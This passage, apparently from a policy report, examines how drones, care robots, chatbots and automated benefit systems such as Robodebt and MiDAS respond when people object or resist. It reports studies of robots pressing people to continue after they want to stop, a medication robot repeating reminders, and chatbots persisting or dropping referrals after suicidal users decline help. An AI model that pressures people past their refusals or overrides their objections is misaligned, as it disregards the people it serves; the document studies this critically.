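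The pilots might also attack the wrong person. Curtis Lavarello, another consultant, fears that they could hit a fleeing pupil or mistake a police officer for the gunman. Misidentification is a familiar problem with cameras, but here the person may have only seconds to object. The drones can pick up sound, so a pilot might hear a boy shout that he isn't the attacker, but the siren that comes with the order to surrender could easily drown him out.

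Marston told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the drones wouldn't break up a schoolyard fight but could be used if a pupil pulled a knife. That is a big extension of their use. A pupil attacking someone with a knife is an emergency, but one standing alone, frightened and refusing to drop it may need time and somebody to talk to. The company should have a written rule that separates the two cases, because its pilots will be under pressure to act fast in both.

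The OECD's *AI-Powered Emergency Response Drones Deployed at Deltona High School* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes the drones as using AI gun detection. This is weak evidence, and the fuller news reports describe people raising the alarm and flying the drones. If software does help pick out the gunman, the pilots need to know how often it is wrong, and they won't have time to study the picture.

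Florida plans to count violent incidents at the schools, measure response times and ask people whether they feel safer. It could learn more by running drills that include unarmed pupils or police officers in the corridor, and counting how often the pilots target the wrong person. The state has already approved another $564,000 for the following school year.

American law barely addresses the use of force by machines. Guariglia (2026) writes in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that lawmakers and residents across the country are realising that no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. His employer, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wants a ban that covers pepper spray, Tasers and physical strikes as well as deadly force. But a ban written only for the police might not apply to drone pilots who work for a private company. Meanwhile,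 the National Police Association supports a bill in Congress that would make it easier for police to use what it calls de-escalation drones.

### Telling surrender from resistance

Whoever controls the use of force on a person has to recognise when that person surrenders. *Hands up, Don’t Shoot!* (Asaro, 2016) considers what this would require of robots that use violent force. The state authorises police to use such force to keep the peace and to protect people from an immediate threat. If the person surrenders, the threat may be over, so a machine that can't recognise surrender may continue using force after its authority to do so has ended.

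Surrender is easy to recognize when someone raises his hands. But someone with pepper gel in his eyes may stagger and claw at his face, and he may be trying to obey an order to lie down without being able to see the floor. A deaf pupil may not hear the order, and a pupil with a broken arm can't raise that arm. A pilot watching on video could mistake any of them for resisting, and software trained mostly on people with their hands in the air would probably make that mistake more often.

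The two possible mistakes can do different amounts of harm. Stopping too early in an empty building may lose the police some time and perhaps a drone, but during a school shooting it may lead to children's deaths. A machine should therefore usually treat any plausible sign of surrender as real, though a pilot might reasonably wait for a gunman among pupils to put down his gun before stopping.

In a related paper, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?*, Asaro asks whether robots of the foreseeable future could meet the legal and moral requirements for police use of force, or whether people would have to revise the law to accommodate them. Robots should have to meet the existing requirements, because the police can choose not to use a robot that can't tell whether a person has surrendered.

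### Robots that insist

A machine may also get people to comply just by giving orders. *Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) reports a series of experiments in which an authority directed people to do a tedious task. The experiments compared a robot with a human, a remote-controlled robot and robots with different bodies. The results suggest that about half of people will continue when a robot tells them to, even after saying they want to stop.

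The researchers didn't find that obedience depended on the robot's body or on how autonomous it seemed. They suggest it may depend more on how much authority people think the robot has. An earlier experiment, *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, compared a human and a robot experimenter and also found that a robot can pressure people into continuing a very boring task.

Neither experiment tested force, and carrying on with a boring task is very different from lying down while a drone hovers over you. The volunteers also weren't prisoners or patients, who may worry about what staff will do if they refuse. A robot on a locked ward would carry the hospital's authority, so if perceived authority matters, people there might be more likely to obey. Researchers should test this guess before hospitals rely on robots to give patients instructions.

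If a robot can calm a dangerous situation by repeating an order, that is much better than using pepper spray. But people may comply without agreeing. If a care home resident says she doesn't want to go back to her room, and a robot keeps telling her to go until she does, she has still objected even though nobody used force. A record with only "returned to room" would omit her objection.

### What hospitals do when they restrain a patient

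American hospitals already have detailed rules for using force on people who resist. The federal rules, published in final form in the Federal Register (2006), cover restraint and seclusion in hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. The table shows the main steps when a patient is violent or harming himself.

| What the rules require | Could software do it? |
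|---|---|
| Staff use restraint only for someone's immediate physical safety, when gentler measures won't work | It could warn of danger, but staff have to judge whether talking to the patient might work |
| A physician or other licensed practitioner orders it for this patient, never as a standing order | No, though it could record the order and the time |
| A physician, other licensed practitioner or trained nurse sees the patient face to face within an hour | No |
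| The order expires after 4 hours for adults, 2 hours for ages 9 to 17, and 1 hour for younger children | It could keep time and warn staff |
| Staff stop as early as possible, even if the order has time left | It could point out that the patient seems calmer |

In an emergency, staff can restrain the patient first and get the order during the restraint or immediately afterwards. A practitioner can renew an order for up to 24 hours, after which a practitioner must examine the patient before anyone writes a new one. Restraining someone for a full day takes at least six orders for an adult and 24 for a seven-year-old. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Time Limits* sets the same age-based limits and also requires a second practitioner to examine the patient and give an opinion after each 24 hours of continuous restraint.

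The ban on standing orders is the biggest obstacle to a machine that restrains people by itself. If a hospital programmed a bed to tighten its straps whenever a patient thrashed, the settings would in effect be a standing order for everyone placed in the bed, approved by a doctor who might never have met them.

The one-hour check must also happen in person, so a video call with a doctor doesn't count. Whoever does it must assess how the patient is reacting and whether the restraint should continue. Sensors could supply some of this information, such as his pulse. But someone in the room can ask him what happened, loosen a strap that is hurting him, and hear him say he will stay calm if released.

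Software is better suited to ending restraint than to starting it. It can reliably remind a busy nurse when a restraint order expires. It could also detect that a patient has stopped struggling and call someone to check whether he is calm or dangerously unwell. A false alarm would send the nurse on an unnecessary trip, but if the software were allowed to prolong restraint, its mistakes would keep patients restrained for longer than necessary.

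Not all of these rules can apply to drones, because a drone can ram someone before a doctor can sign anything. Time limits are more useful for machines that hold or confine people. But the in-person check would work well in schools. If a pilot in Texas pepper-sprays a pupil in Florida, someone at the school should go to the pupil at once, treat him, and find out whether he was the person the pilot was looking for.

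## How could a system recognise an objection, and what should it do next?

A system has to notice an objection before it can respond well to it, and objections can be easy to miss. The pilot of a school drone may have only seconds to tell whether someone is resisting or surrendering. Software in a care home usually has longer, but many of the people it acts on have dementia, and some can't speak.

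### Signs of an objection

Suppose a robot helps to wash a care home resident. She has several ways to object, and software could misread all of them.

| Sign | What software might pick up | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain words | "No", "stop", "leave me alone" | She may be talking to someone else, or her speech may be slurred |
| Repeated requests | The same request on several days | Each device or carer hears it once and nobody adds them up |
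| Pulling away | Movement, or force against the robot's arm | She may be having a spasm or reaching for a towel |
| Distress | Crying, screaming, faster breathing | She may be upset about something else |
| Avoidance | She leaves whenever the robot arrives | She may have somewhere else to be |

The Resistiveness to Care Scale, from nursing research, is a tested list of such signs in people with dementia. *Nurturing Attentiveness* lists its 13 behaviours, which include turning or pulling away, pushing, grabbing, hitting, crying, saying no and clenching the mouth. In the original version, an observer scores each behaviour from 0 to 4 for how long it lasts and rates it as mild, moderate or extreme. *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads* gives the range of total scores as 0 to 156. The maximum is consistent with multiplying the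 number of behaviours by the top scores for duration and intensity (13 × 4 × 3).

The scale measures how much someone resists, not whether she objects. On that reading, a resident who says one firm "no" and then sits still scores at most 3 out of 156, so an alarm set to go off at a score of 20 would miss her objection.

Human observers use the scale fairly consistently. *Reducing care-resistant behaviors during oral hygiene in persons with dementia* reports that the scale's developers tested it on 68 people and got kappa values, which measure agreement beyond chance, of 0.82 to 0.92. But they designed it for use with videotape, and when the researchers on the mouth care project tried filming, they had problems with small bathrooms and privacy, and a resident might object more to being filmed than to having their teeth brushed.

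A system can interpret the behaviour correctly without identifying its cause. *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals* (Backhouse, Killett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 71 sources on dementia care and lists causes including pain, hunger, delusions, not recognising the carer, and carers who act too quickly or don't listen. *Navigating resistive behavior that adversely affects the intake of food and fluids* adds that someone who resists food may be physically uncomfortable or may be losing the will to live, so staff have to assess each case separately. Resistance caused by pain is still an objection. A woman who stiffens because her shoulder hurts is objecting to having her arm lifted, though perhaps not to being washed.

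Facial expressions are a poor guide to whether someone objects. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that facial movements don't reliably reveal emotions. Angry people often don't scowl, and people scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. A pain scale for people with advanced dementia counts the face as only one of five items, alongside breathing, sounds, body language and whether anyone can console the person.

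Avoidance is probably the hardest sign of objection to read. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates a robot that reminds a resident to take his medicine. He snoozes the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that he hasn't taken the medicine. He may have forgotten, or he may have acknowledged the reminder just to make the robot go away.

For people who don't speak, the best comparison is with their own usual behaviour. If a man always rocks in his chair, the rocking itself isn't a signal, but stopping when the robot comes in may be an objection. Carers who know him can describe some of his usual behaviour. *What are the factors associated with people with advanced dementia refusing assistance* uses a 13-item questionnaire that asks about refusals over the past month, such as clamping the jaw or pushing the carer away. A system could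 start from answers to such a questionnaire rather than from the behaviour of an average resident.

Designers can also make objecting easier. PARO, a robot seal used in dementia care, has its power switch hidden between its tail fins, and a study quoted in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) found that older people with dementia didn't know how to turn it on or off. A big red button would take much of the guesswork out of stopping it.

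### How sure does the system need to be?

A system will rarely be certain, so it needs a rule for acting on a guess. Let p be the probability that the behaviour is an objection. If the system carries on, it may ignore a real objection, at a cost I. If it stops, it may stop needlessly, at a cost N. Stopping has the lower expected cost when

p × I > (1 − p) × N, or equivalently p > N ÷ (N + I).

A needless stop does little harm when a system is washing someone's hair. If the harm of a needless stop (N) is 1 and the harm of ignoring a real objection (I) is 9, the system should treat the behaviour as an objection whenever the probability that it is one (p) is above 10%, which is 1 ÷ (1 + 9). If a robotic hoist is carrying a man from his bed to a chair, stopping halfway could injure him. If N is 30 and I is still 9, the threshold rises to 30 ÷ 39, or about 77%.

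If p is 50% in both cases, the rule stops the hair wash but not the hoist, even though the man in the hoist is just as likely to be objecting as the woman at the basin. The system should finish lowering him into the chair, then stop and find out what was wrong. Logging "no objection" because p was below 77% would confuse the danger of stopping with the evidence about what he wants.

The formula also leaves out the harm that stopping can do when the objection is real. Halting the hoist could hurt the man whether or not he objects to it. So the formula helps to decide when to treat behaviour as an objection, but someone still has to decide whether to override that objection.

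It also leaves open who sets the costs. In *A qualitative study of family members’ perspectives regarding decision-making*, relatives of nursing home residents accepted care despite a refusal if it served the resident's needs, but not if it served the institution's routines. One son described his mother asking for the toilet at a mealtime and being told to go in her underwear. If a home counts a disrupted lunch as part of N, and this adds 5 to the cost of a needless stop at the basin, the threshold rises from 10% to 40%. The software will then apply that threshold to every resident without anyone having to say it aloud. Residents and their families should have a say in these numbers, and staff convenience should be a separate entry that an inspector can see.

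### When people are afraid to object

Some people stay silent because they fear what staff will do if they complain. No sensor can detect an objection that someone successfully hides, but a system can avoid treating silence as agreement.

Suppose 30% of the patients on a ward object to a monitor. If one in ten objectors keeps quiet, a silent patient has about a 4% chance of being an objector. If nine in ten keep quiet, the chance rises to about 28%, well above the 10% threshold in the hair-washing example. In the second case, staff should ask a silent patient whether she objects, preferably through someone who has no control over her leave or discharge.

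The 30% figure has to come from a source such as an anonymous survey or interviews with former patients. If the system learns from complaints instead, the ward that frightens people most will appear to have the fewest objectors, because frightened people are less likely to complain.

### A robot that can take no for an answer

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, made one of the most explicit attempts to program a response to refusal. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes a small humanoid robot called Nao that brings a patient her medicine, reminds her to take it, and emails an overseer, usually a doctor, when it calculates that her refusal is serious enough to report.

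The robot has duties to prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. Each possible action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) works through the case of a patient who doesn't want a drug that would make her slightly more comfortable.

| Action | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
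|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the overseer | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

The robot's program subtracts one action's scores from the other's, duty by duty, instead of adding up each row. This gives 0, +2 and −4 for notifying the doctor. The program then checks these differences against a list of minimum requirements. In this case, the robot does not notify the doctor.

A machine-learning program produced the requirements. The Andersons began with a related dilemma, in which a patient refuses treatment and a clinician must accept that or try again to change her mind. Their scoring allowed 18 versions of this dilemma. They gave the program four versions on which they believed medical ethicists agreed, along with the same four reversed as examples of wrong answers. The program started with a rule so loose that it ranked any action above any other, then tightened the rule until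 it accepted all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The final rule also matched the ethicists' consensus on the other 14 versions.

Under the rule, a clinician should challenge a refusal if it "isn't fully autonomous" and accepting it would either involve any harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit. The robot notifies the overseer instead of trying again.

The doctor enters when the medicine is due, the worst harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm takes to develop, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how long before that benefit is lost. The scores for doing nothing get worse as the hours pass, and the robot reminds the patient once that becomes preferable to waiting. If she still refuses, the robot accepts her refusal until she could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. It then emails the doctor, though with the mild painkiller this may never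 happen.

*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) describes a later version in which the robot has seven duties, including keeping itself charged. Its inputs include "refused medication" and "ignored warning". In the paper's example, a reminder scores 0 for respecting autonomy, warning the patient scores −1 and notifying scores −2. The reminder's score seems right for the first reminder but too high for the tenth.

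### What the robot leaves out

The Andersons showed that a robot can give weight to a refusal without treating it as an absolute veto, and that engineers can trace the robot's decision back to the cases behind it. The robot's last resort is fairly mild, since it sends an email and never forces anyone to take a pill.

Anderson and Anderson (2014) also tested rules of this kind in *GenEth*, by putting 28 questions from four fields to five ethicists, but not to any patients. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. One of them was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time, and without that person the figure is 85%. About 60% of the questions were cases the system had trained on. The ethicists disagreed most about whether to try again to change a patient's mind, which is the dilemma that produced the robot's original rule.

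The robot's main limitation here is that someone else has to work out that a shrug or a closed mouth means no. It also doesn't take into account the patient's reason for refusing, which is one of the main things clinicians ask about before treating over an objection. The robot responds the same way to a woman who refuses a tablet because it makes her vomit as to one who thinks it is poison, although a doctor would want to know about the vomiting straight away.

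The 2010 article also assumes that the patient is a competent adult, but drops the condition that her refusal be less than fully autonomous. Under that version, the robot reports a competent woman's settled refusal, whereas the original rule would have had it accept her decision. Telling her doctor may be reasonable, since he might otherwise prescribe assuming that she is taking the drug. Using the email to send someone to press her to take it is harder to justify.

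Hooker and Kim object to relying on ethicists' intuitions, which can be inconsistent, and to scoring autonomy at all. They say that if a company could benefit 10,000 people by getting an innocent manager jailed, the system would need to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to forbid it. They can't see why that number should depend on how many people benefit. The problem hardly arises when a robot is dealing with one patient and one pill, but it would if a care home let the robot count the convenience of 12 staff as a benefit.

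Under their alternative, interference doesn't violate autonomy if the person has given informed consent to it. This suggests improving the robot by letting the patient agree in advance which missed medicines it may report, and to whom. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* instead proposes that machines eventually count autonomy only as part of a patient's welfare. Such a machine could override a capable patient whenever it calculated that she would be better off, and she would have to rely on that calculation.

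### After the refusal

A designer first has to decide whether the system waits for permission before acting. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) compares medication support that asks for confirmation, support that acts but lets the user undo the action, and support that is fully automatic. An undo button is convenient for someone quick and confident, but a person with dementia may not find it in time, so the system should ask them first.

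Suppose it asks, and she says no to a wash. A sensible sequence has five steps, and each can fail.

1. **Pause.** The robot moves back and goes quiet. Pressing on when someone is uncertain can itself cause a refusal, according to *Reducing refusals of care through improved personal care interactions*, so this may be all she needs. It fails if the robot simply starts again after 60 seconds whatever she does.

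2. **Explain.** The robot says what it wants to do and why, in short sentences. Backhouse and colleagues report that clear, concise instructions go with fewer refusals, and patronising or controlling talk with more. But an explanation that gives only the reasons to say yes is a sales pitch, and she may have understood perfectly well the first time.

3. **Offer another way.** There is some evidence that music and towel baths reduce refusals. She might also prefer a human carer, or tomorrow. The offer is a sham if every option ends with her being washed tonight, so "no wash" should usually be on the list. Music needs some care too, because it can make a wash pleasant or just distract her from one she doesn't want.

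4. **Call a person.** A carer may see at once that she is cold. But *Provision of dementia-specific care in nursing homes in North Rhine-Westphalia (Germany)* describes homes where staff passed over residents' wishes, partly for lack of time. If nobody comes, the robot should leave the wash undone unless waiting is dangerous. If somebody does come, that person needs the power to call it off and not just a pair of strong arms.

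5. **Record.** The record should include what she said or did, what the system tried and how it ended. "Washed after prompting" could hide four refusals. A note that she is "resistive" may follow her around and become an argument for sedating her, which could stop her objecting without making her any happier about the wash.

The order can change. If she is screaming, the robot should stop and call someone before it explains anything.

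### Asking again and again

Repeating the request is a tempting way to get past a refusal. The version of the Andersons' robot in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* reminds a patient every five minutes for two hours, or 24 times. If each reminder had a 5% chance of making her give in, independently of the others, she would give in 71% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁴). The doctor would learn very little from her eventual "yes" about what she wants. A human carer would get tired or embarrassed long before the 24th reminder, but a robot wouldn't. People can also find it hard to defy a robot, even when the task is boring.

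A second request is easier to defend if something has changed. The patient may have been half asleep the first time, or the danger of missing the dose may have grown. In the Andersons' original design, the reasons for reminding similarly get stronger as harm approaches. A system should also have a fixed limit on repeat requests, after which it asks another person what to do.

A system can also fail by giving up too easily. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. The user is one of the chatbot's principals, unlike a patient watched by a camera on a ward. But the refusals were in plain words, so the only difficulty was deciding what to do next.

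Every conversation included a referral to outside help, but the chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. The chatbots continued through only 1.26 more refusals when a user stated an intent to act than when a user expressed a passive wish to be dead. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped after fewer refusals.

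Repeating a referral and checking on the user's safety turned out to be separate behaviours. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never asked whether the user was safe after a change of subject, while the Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal. The models urged the user to get help in 8,818 replies, and asked what was stopping the user in only 2% of those. That question seems the obvious one to ask, because someone who won't ring a crisis line for fear that the police will come needs a different answer from someone who rang last week and waited an hour.

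Nepal and colleagues don't claim to know how persistent a chatbot should be, and they didn't measure whether anyone would have sought help. The user in their tests never explained or softened a refusal, though real people do. Consumer apps may also add safeguards that these tests bypassed.

Research on care robots tends to favour respecting a person's refusal. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), residents, carers and others agreed that a resident who turns down therapy after a robot's reminder should make the final decision. Carers were more cautious about residents walking back to their rooms alone, and some put safety first. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025) describes a medication robot for people with dementia that offers graded help under the user's control. Its results come from healthy adults and people involved in dementia care, so they provide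 little evidence of how the robot would respond to someone who refuses to open her mouth.

*Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) analyses the developer's ethical code for ElliQ, a talking robot already used in the homes of older people who live alone. Under the company's rules, if a carer suggests a goal, such as a daily walk, ElliQ needs the user's agreement before promoting it. It must also limit how often it approaches the user each day and learn what they would rather not do. However, if the user connects ElliQ to their clinicians, the clinicians set some goals themselves, including medication instructions. These are good rules, but the paper studies the company's documents rather than the robot's behaviour, and two of its authors work for the developer, one as chief executive. It would be worth finding out what ElliQ does when a user agrees to a daily walk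 and then refuses five days in a row.

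## What recourse does a person have after an automated decision?

People often learn of an automated penalty only after it has taken effect, perhaps when a tax refund fails to arrive, and they then have to persuade an institution to undo it. A care home resident, by contrast, can refuse a wash before it starts. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system both kept penalising people for years while many of them protested that the computer was wrong. Neither used sophisticated technology. MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*. But both schemes are over, so we can see what happened to the objections.

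### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used tax records to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. By law, a person's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight, but the tax records showed what an employer had paid her over a longer period, often the whole year. The program divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what she had declared.

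Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half. If her employer's return covered the whole year, the program would spread her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. She would appear to have failed to report A$1,000 in every fortnight she spent on benefits, although she had reported her income correctly.

Robodebt moved the burden of proof from the government to the individual, according to the royal commission that investigated the scheme, in an overview reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Before Robodebt, officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year. They contacted the person and, if that didn't resolve the discrepancy, asked her employer for details. Under Robodebt, she had to go online and disprove the government's figure. If she didn't reply, the program averaged her income, raised a debt and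 could add a 10% penalty. Some people truthfully confirmed their total pay for the year online, and the program used that answer to raise a debt against them.

Disproving the figure could be very hard. The reviews went back up to five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. The department also refused to review some debts unless people produced payslips or bank statements, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

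According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Nobody has established a single error rate. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people got in touch, so the royal commission concluded that 60% of the planned reviews could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. By late January 2017, 76% of the people in the online scheme had debts based on averaging. Some of them may have owed money, but averaging alone couldn't show that they did.

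Some people objected successfully. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set debts aside because an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those debts but kept using the same rule on everyone else. It didn't appeal the decisions, and so avoided the risk of a ruling it couldn't ignore. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people couldn't easily learn that the argument worked. When a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case.

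A second Federal Court case, *Amato*, helped to end the scheme. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government conceded the case, and in November the minister announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. It later refunded what people had paid.

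In June 2026 Justice Beach of the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation and called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration". Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people have registered for a share. That averages roughly A$3,500 each after the company that funded the lawsuit takes A$35 million.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials generally not start or continue collecting a debt while the person is disputing it. This would help a great deal, because an agency that already has the money has less reason to answer a complaint.

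### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in 2013 to detect fraud, decide cases and collect the money. MiDAS calculated income in much the same way as Robodebt. It averaged a person's pay over a quarter and assigned the average to every week, even if she had truthfully reported no income in some of them, according to an earlier opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. If the average didn't match what she had reported, the system automatically sent her a questionnaire.

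The person had 10 days to answer the questionnaire online, or 14 on paper. The agency's rules treated anyone who didn't answer in time as having deliberately lied. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the person also said that she hadn't meant to mislead anyone. The program had no way of assessing whether people had meant to deceive, although that was the accusation. It often sent the questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using, according to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the program also often accused people without having all the relevant information, because of a separate fault in importing data.

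Patti Jo Cahoo received a demand to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380, four times that amount. The agency had posted its questionnaire to her account in 2014, the year after she stopped claiming benefits. She admitted that she had sometimes deleted the agency's emails, so she was partly responsible for missing the questionnaire, but missing it didn't show that she had committed fraud. People had 30 days to appeal. After that, the system sent a demand, and if they didn't pay, the agency could take their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

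A state review later examined 22,427 of about 53,600 cases (Associated Press, 2017) and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, although some of these people may have received too much money through an honest mistake. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the total wrongly accused at about 40,000. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt.

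The automated decisions stopped in August 2015, after staff told the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often. The following month, a federal labour official told her that fraud decisions required a full investigation and that an automated system could not make them. She disputed this, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer identified. In January 2024, more than eight years after the automated decisions ended, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of the people accused.

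### Does a human reviewer help?

A natural response to these cases is to require a person to check the computer's decisions, and records from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency give a rough idea of how much that achieves. The 93% figure is for cases the computer decided alone, and staff had played some part in the rest. In 2017 the agency was reviewing about 28,000 more decisions from the same period, and it reversed 47.5% of those it reviewed that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

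So fraud findings may have been more reliable when staff were involved, although the two groups of cases probably differed in other ways too. Nearly half of the findings involving staff were still wrong. One likely reason is that staff had to follow the same decision rules as the computer, including the one that treated silence as fraud, and couldn't correct them.

In 2022 Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the promise of it makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. It also lets officials blame the reviewer when something goes wrong, instead of whoever chose the system. Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm suits the task and that their proposed oversight works. The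 public or its representatives would review the agency's evidence before it could go ahead. This would give the institution the burden of proof that Robodebt had put on the person accused.

Several experiments support Green's pessimism.

- In 2019 Green and Yiling Chen asked 554 people online to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court or be rearrested if released before trial. People who saw an algorithm's risk score still made worse predictions than the algorithm alone. They couldn't judge how accurate it was, and the scores pushed up their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones.
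- In 2023 a German-led team gave 27 radiologists mammograms with what they thought were an AI's assessments, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating for 82% of the images when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.
- In 2025 the European Commission's research centre reported on 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with computer recommendations. They were as likely to follow a program that discriminated as one designed to be fair.
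- Also in 2025, University of Washington researchers asked 528 people to choose job applicants. With no AI, or an unbiased one, they picked white and non-white applicants at similar rates. With a severely biased one, they followed its preferences about 90% of the time.

Human reviewers don't always defer to an algorithm. In experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no general tendency to follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, though, people were more inclined to follow advice that matched stereotypes about ethnic minorities. A reviewer who overrules the algorithm selectively in this way could do more harm than one who always agrees with it.

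None of these experiments let the affected person put her case to the reviewer. A patient who says the AI is wrong about her scan gives the radiologist no new information, but someone contesting a benefits decision might give the official a payslip. So the experiments are better evidence about routine sign-off than about a proper appeal. It would be useful to test how much an objection changes reviewers' decisions.

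### Time, evidence and the power to stop

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that a check has to come before the harmful step, use evidence the system didn't use, and be able to stop the action. The paper is about newer AI systems, but Robodebt and MiDAS met none of these conditions.

The time officials have to review a case depends partly on staffing. By late 2016 Robodebt was sending out 20,000 notices a week, roughly as many as officials had previously reviewed in a year. If checking a case properly took an hour, the old workload needed about ten full-time reviewers and the new one more than 500, and the predicted savings depended on not hiring them. Managers in the department also measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, so an official who spent a morning establishing that someone owed nothing lowered both figures.

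Reviewers need independent evidence, even when they have plenty of time. A Robodebt whistleblower reported that staff were not allowed to check the computer's results against evidence that people or their employers had already provided. Under that rule, staff could only confirm that the program's arithmetic was correct. The Kentucky judge who let Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit proceed likewise objected to arrests based on a face match without corroborating evidence.

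A person can have the formal power to stop an action and still find it hard to use. Consultants advised Michigan to have the computer recommend decisions for an examiner to review, which was better than what the agency did. But under their proposal, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only if they rejected the computer's recommendation. Busy examiners would soon have learned that accepting it was easier. It would make more sense to require a second signature for every finding of fraud, whether a person or the computer proposed it.

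Staff at Michigan's collections unit couldn't help people who called to dispute a fraud finding. They told callers to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy didn't allow transfers between its toll-free numbers. The head of the unit said she had no power to stop collections. Even when someone intervenes successfully, everyone who might act has to be told, as the cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School showed.

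Review also protects few people if it happens only on request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program makes wrong decisions about 1,000 people. Of these, 400 find out before the deadline, 100 appeal, and reviewers correct 90 of those cases. The reviewers are right 90% of the time, but 910 errors remain uncorrected. A care home resident faces a similar problem if she has to challenge her confinement in court after the authorities have approved it. An institution that finds such errors on appeal should check similar cases, which Australia's government avoided doing for years.

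### Objecting under European and British law

Article 21 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, lets a person object when an organisation uses her data for a public task or for its own legitimate interests. She must give reasons that relate to her own situation. The organisation must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests or needs the data for a legal claim. She can also demand that it restrict its use of the data while it considers her objection.

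This right means an organisation must justify continuing to use a person's data after they object. Britain kept it after leaving the EU, so a patient in Miss B's position could use it against a hospital trust that films her as part of its public task. The trust might well answer that her safety is a compelling ground for continuing. The right doesn't apply when the law requires the organisation to use the data.

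Article 22 covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation in the EU can use such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, she has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them and includes suitable safeguards. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, she can insist on human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

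Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made the rules on automated decisions harder to evade. In 2023 the court held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, so the lender can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve the result without scrutiny. In 2025 it held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system actually used their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough.

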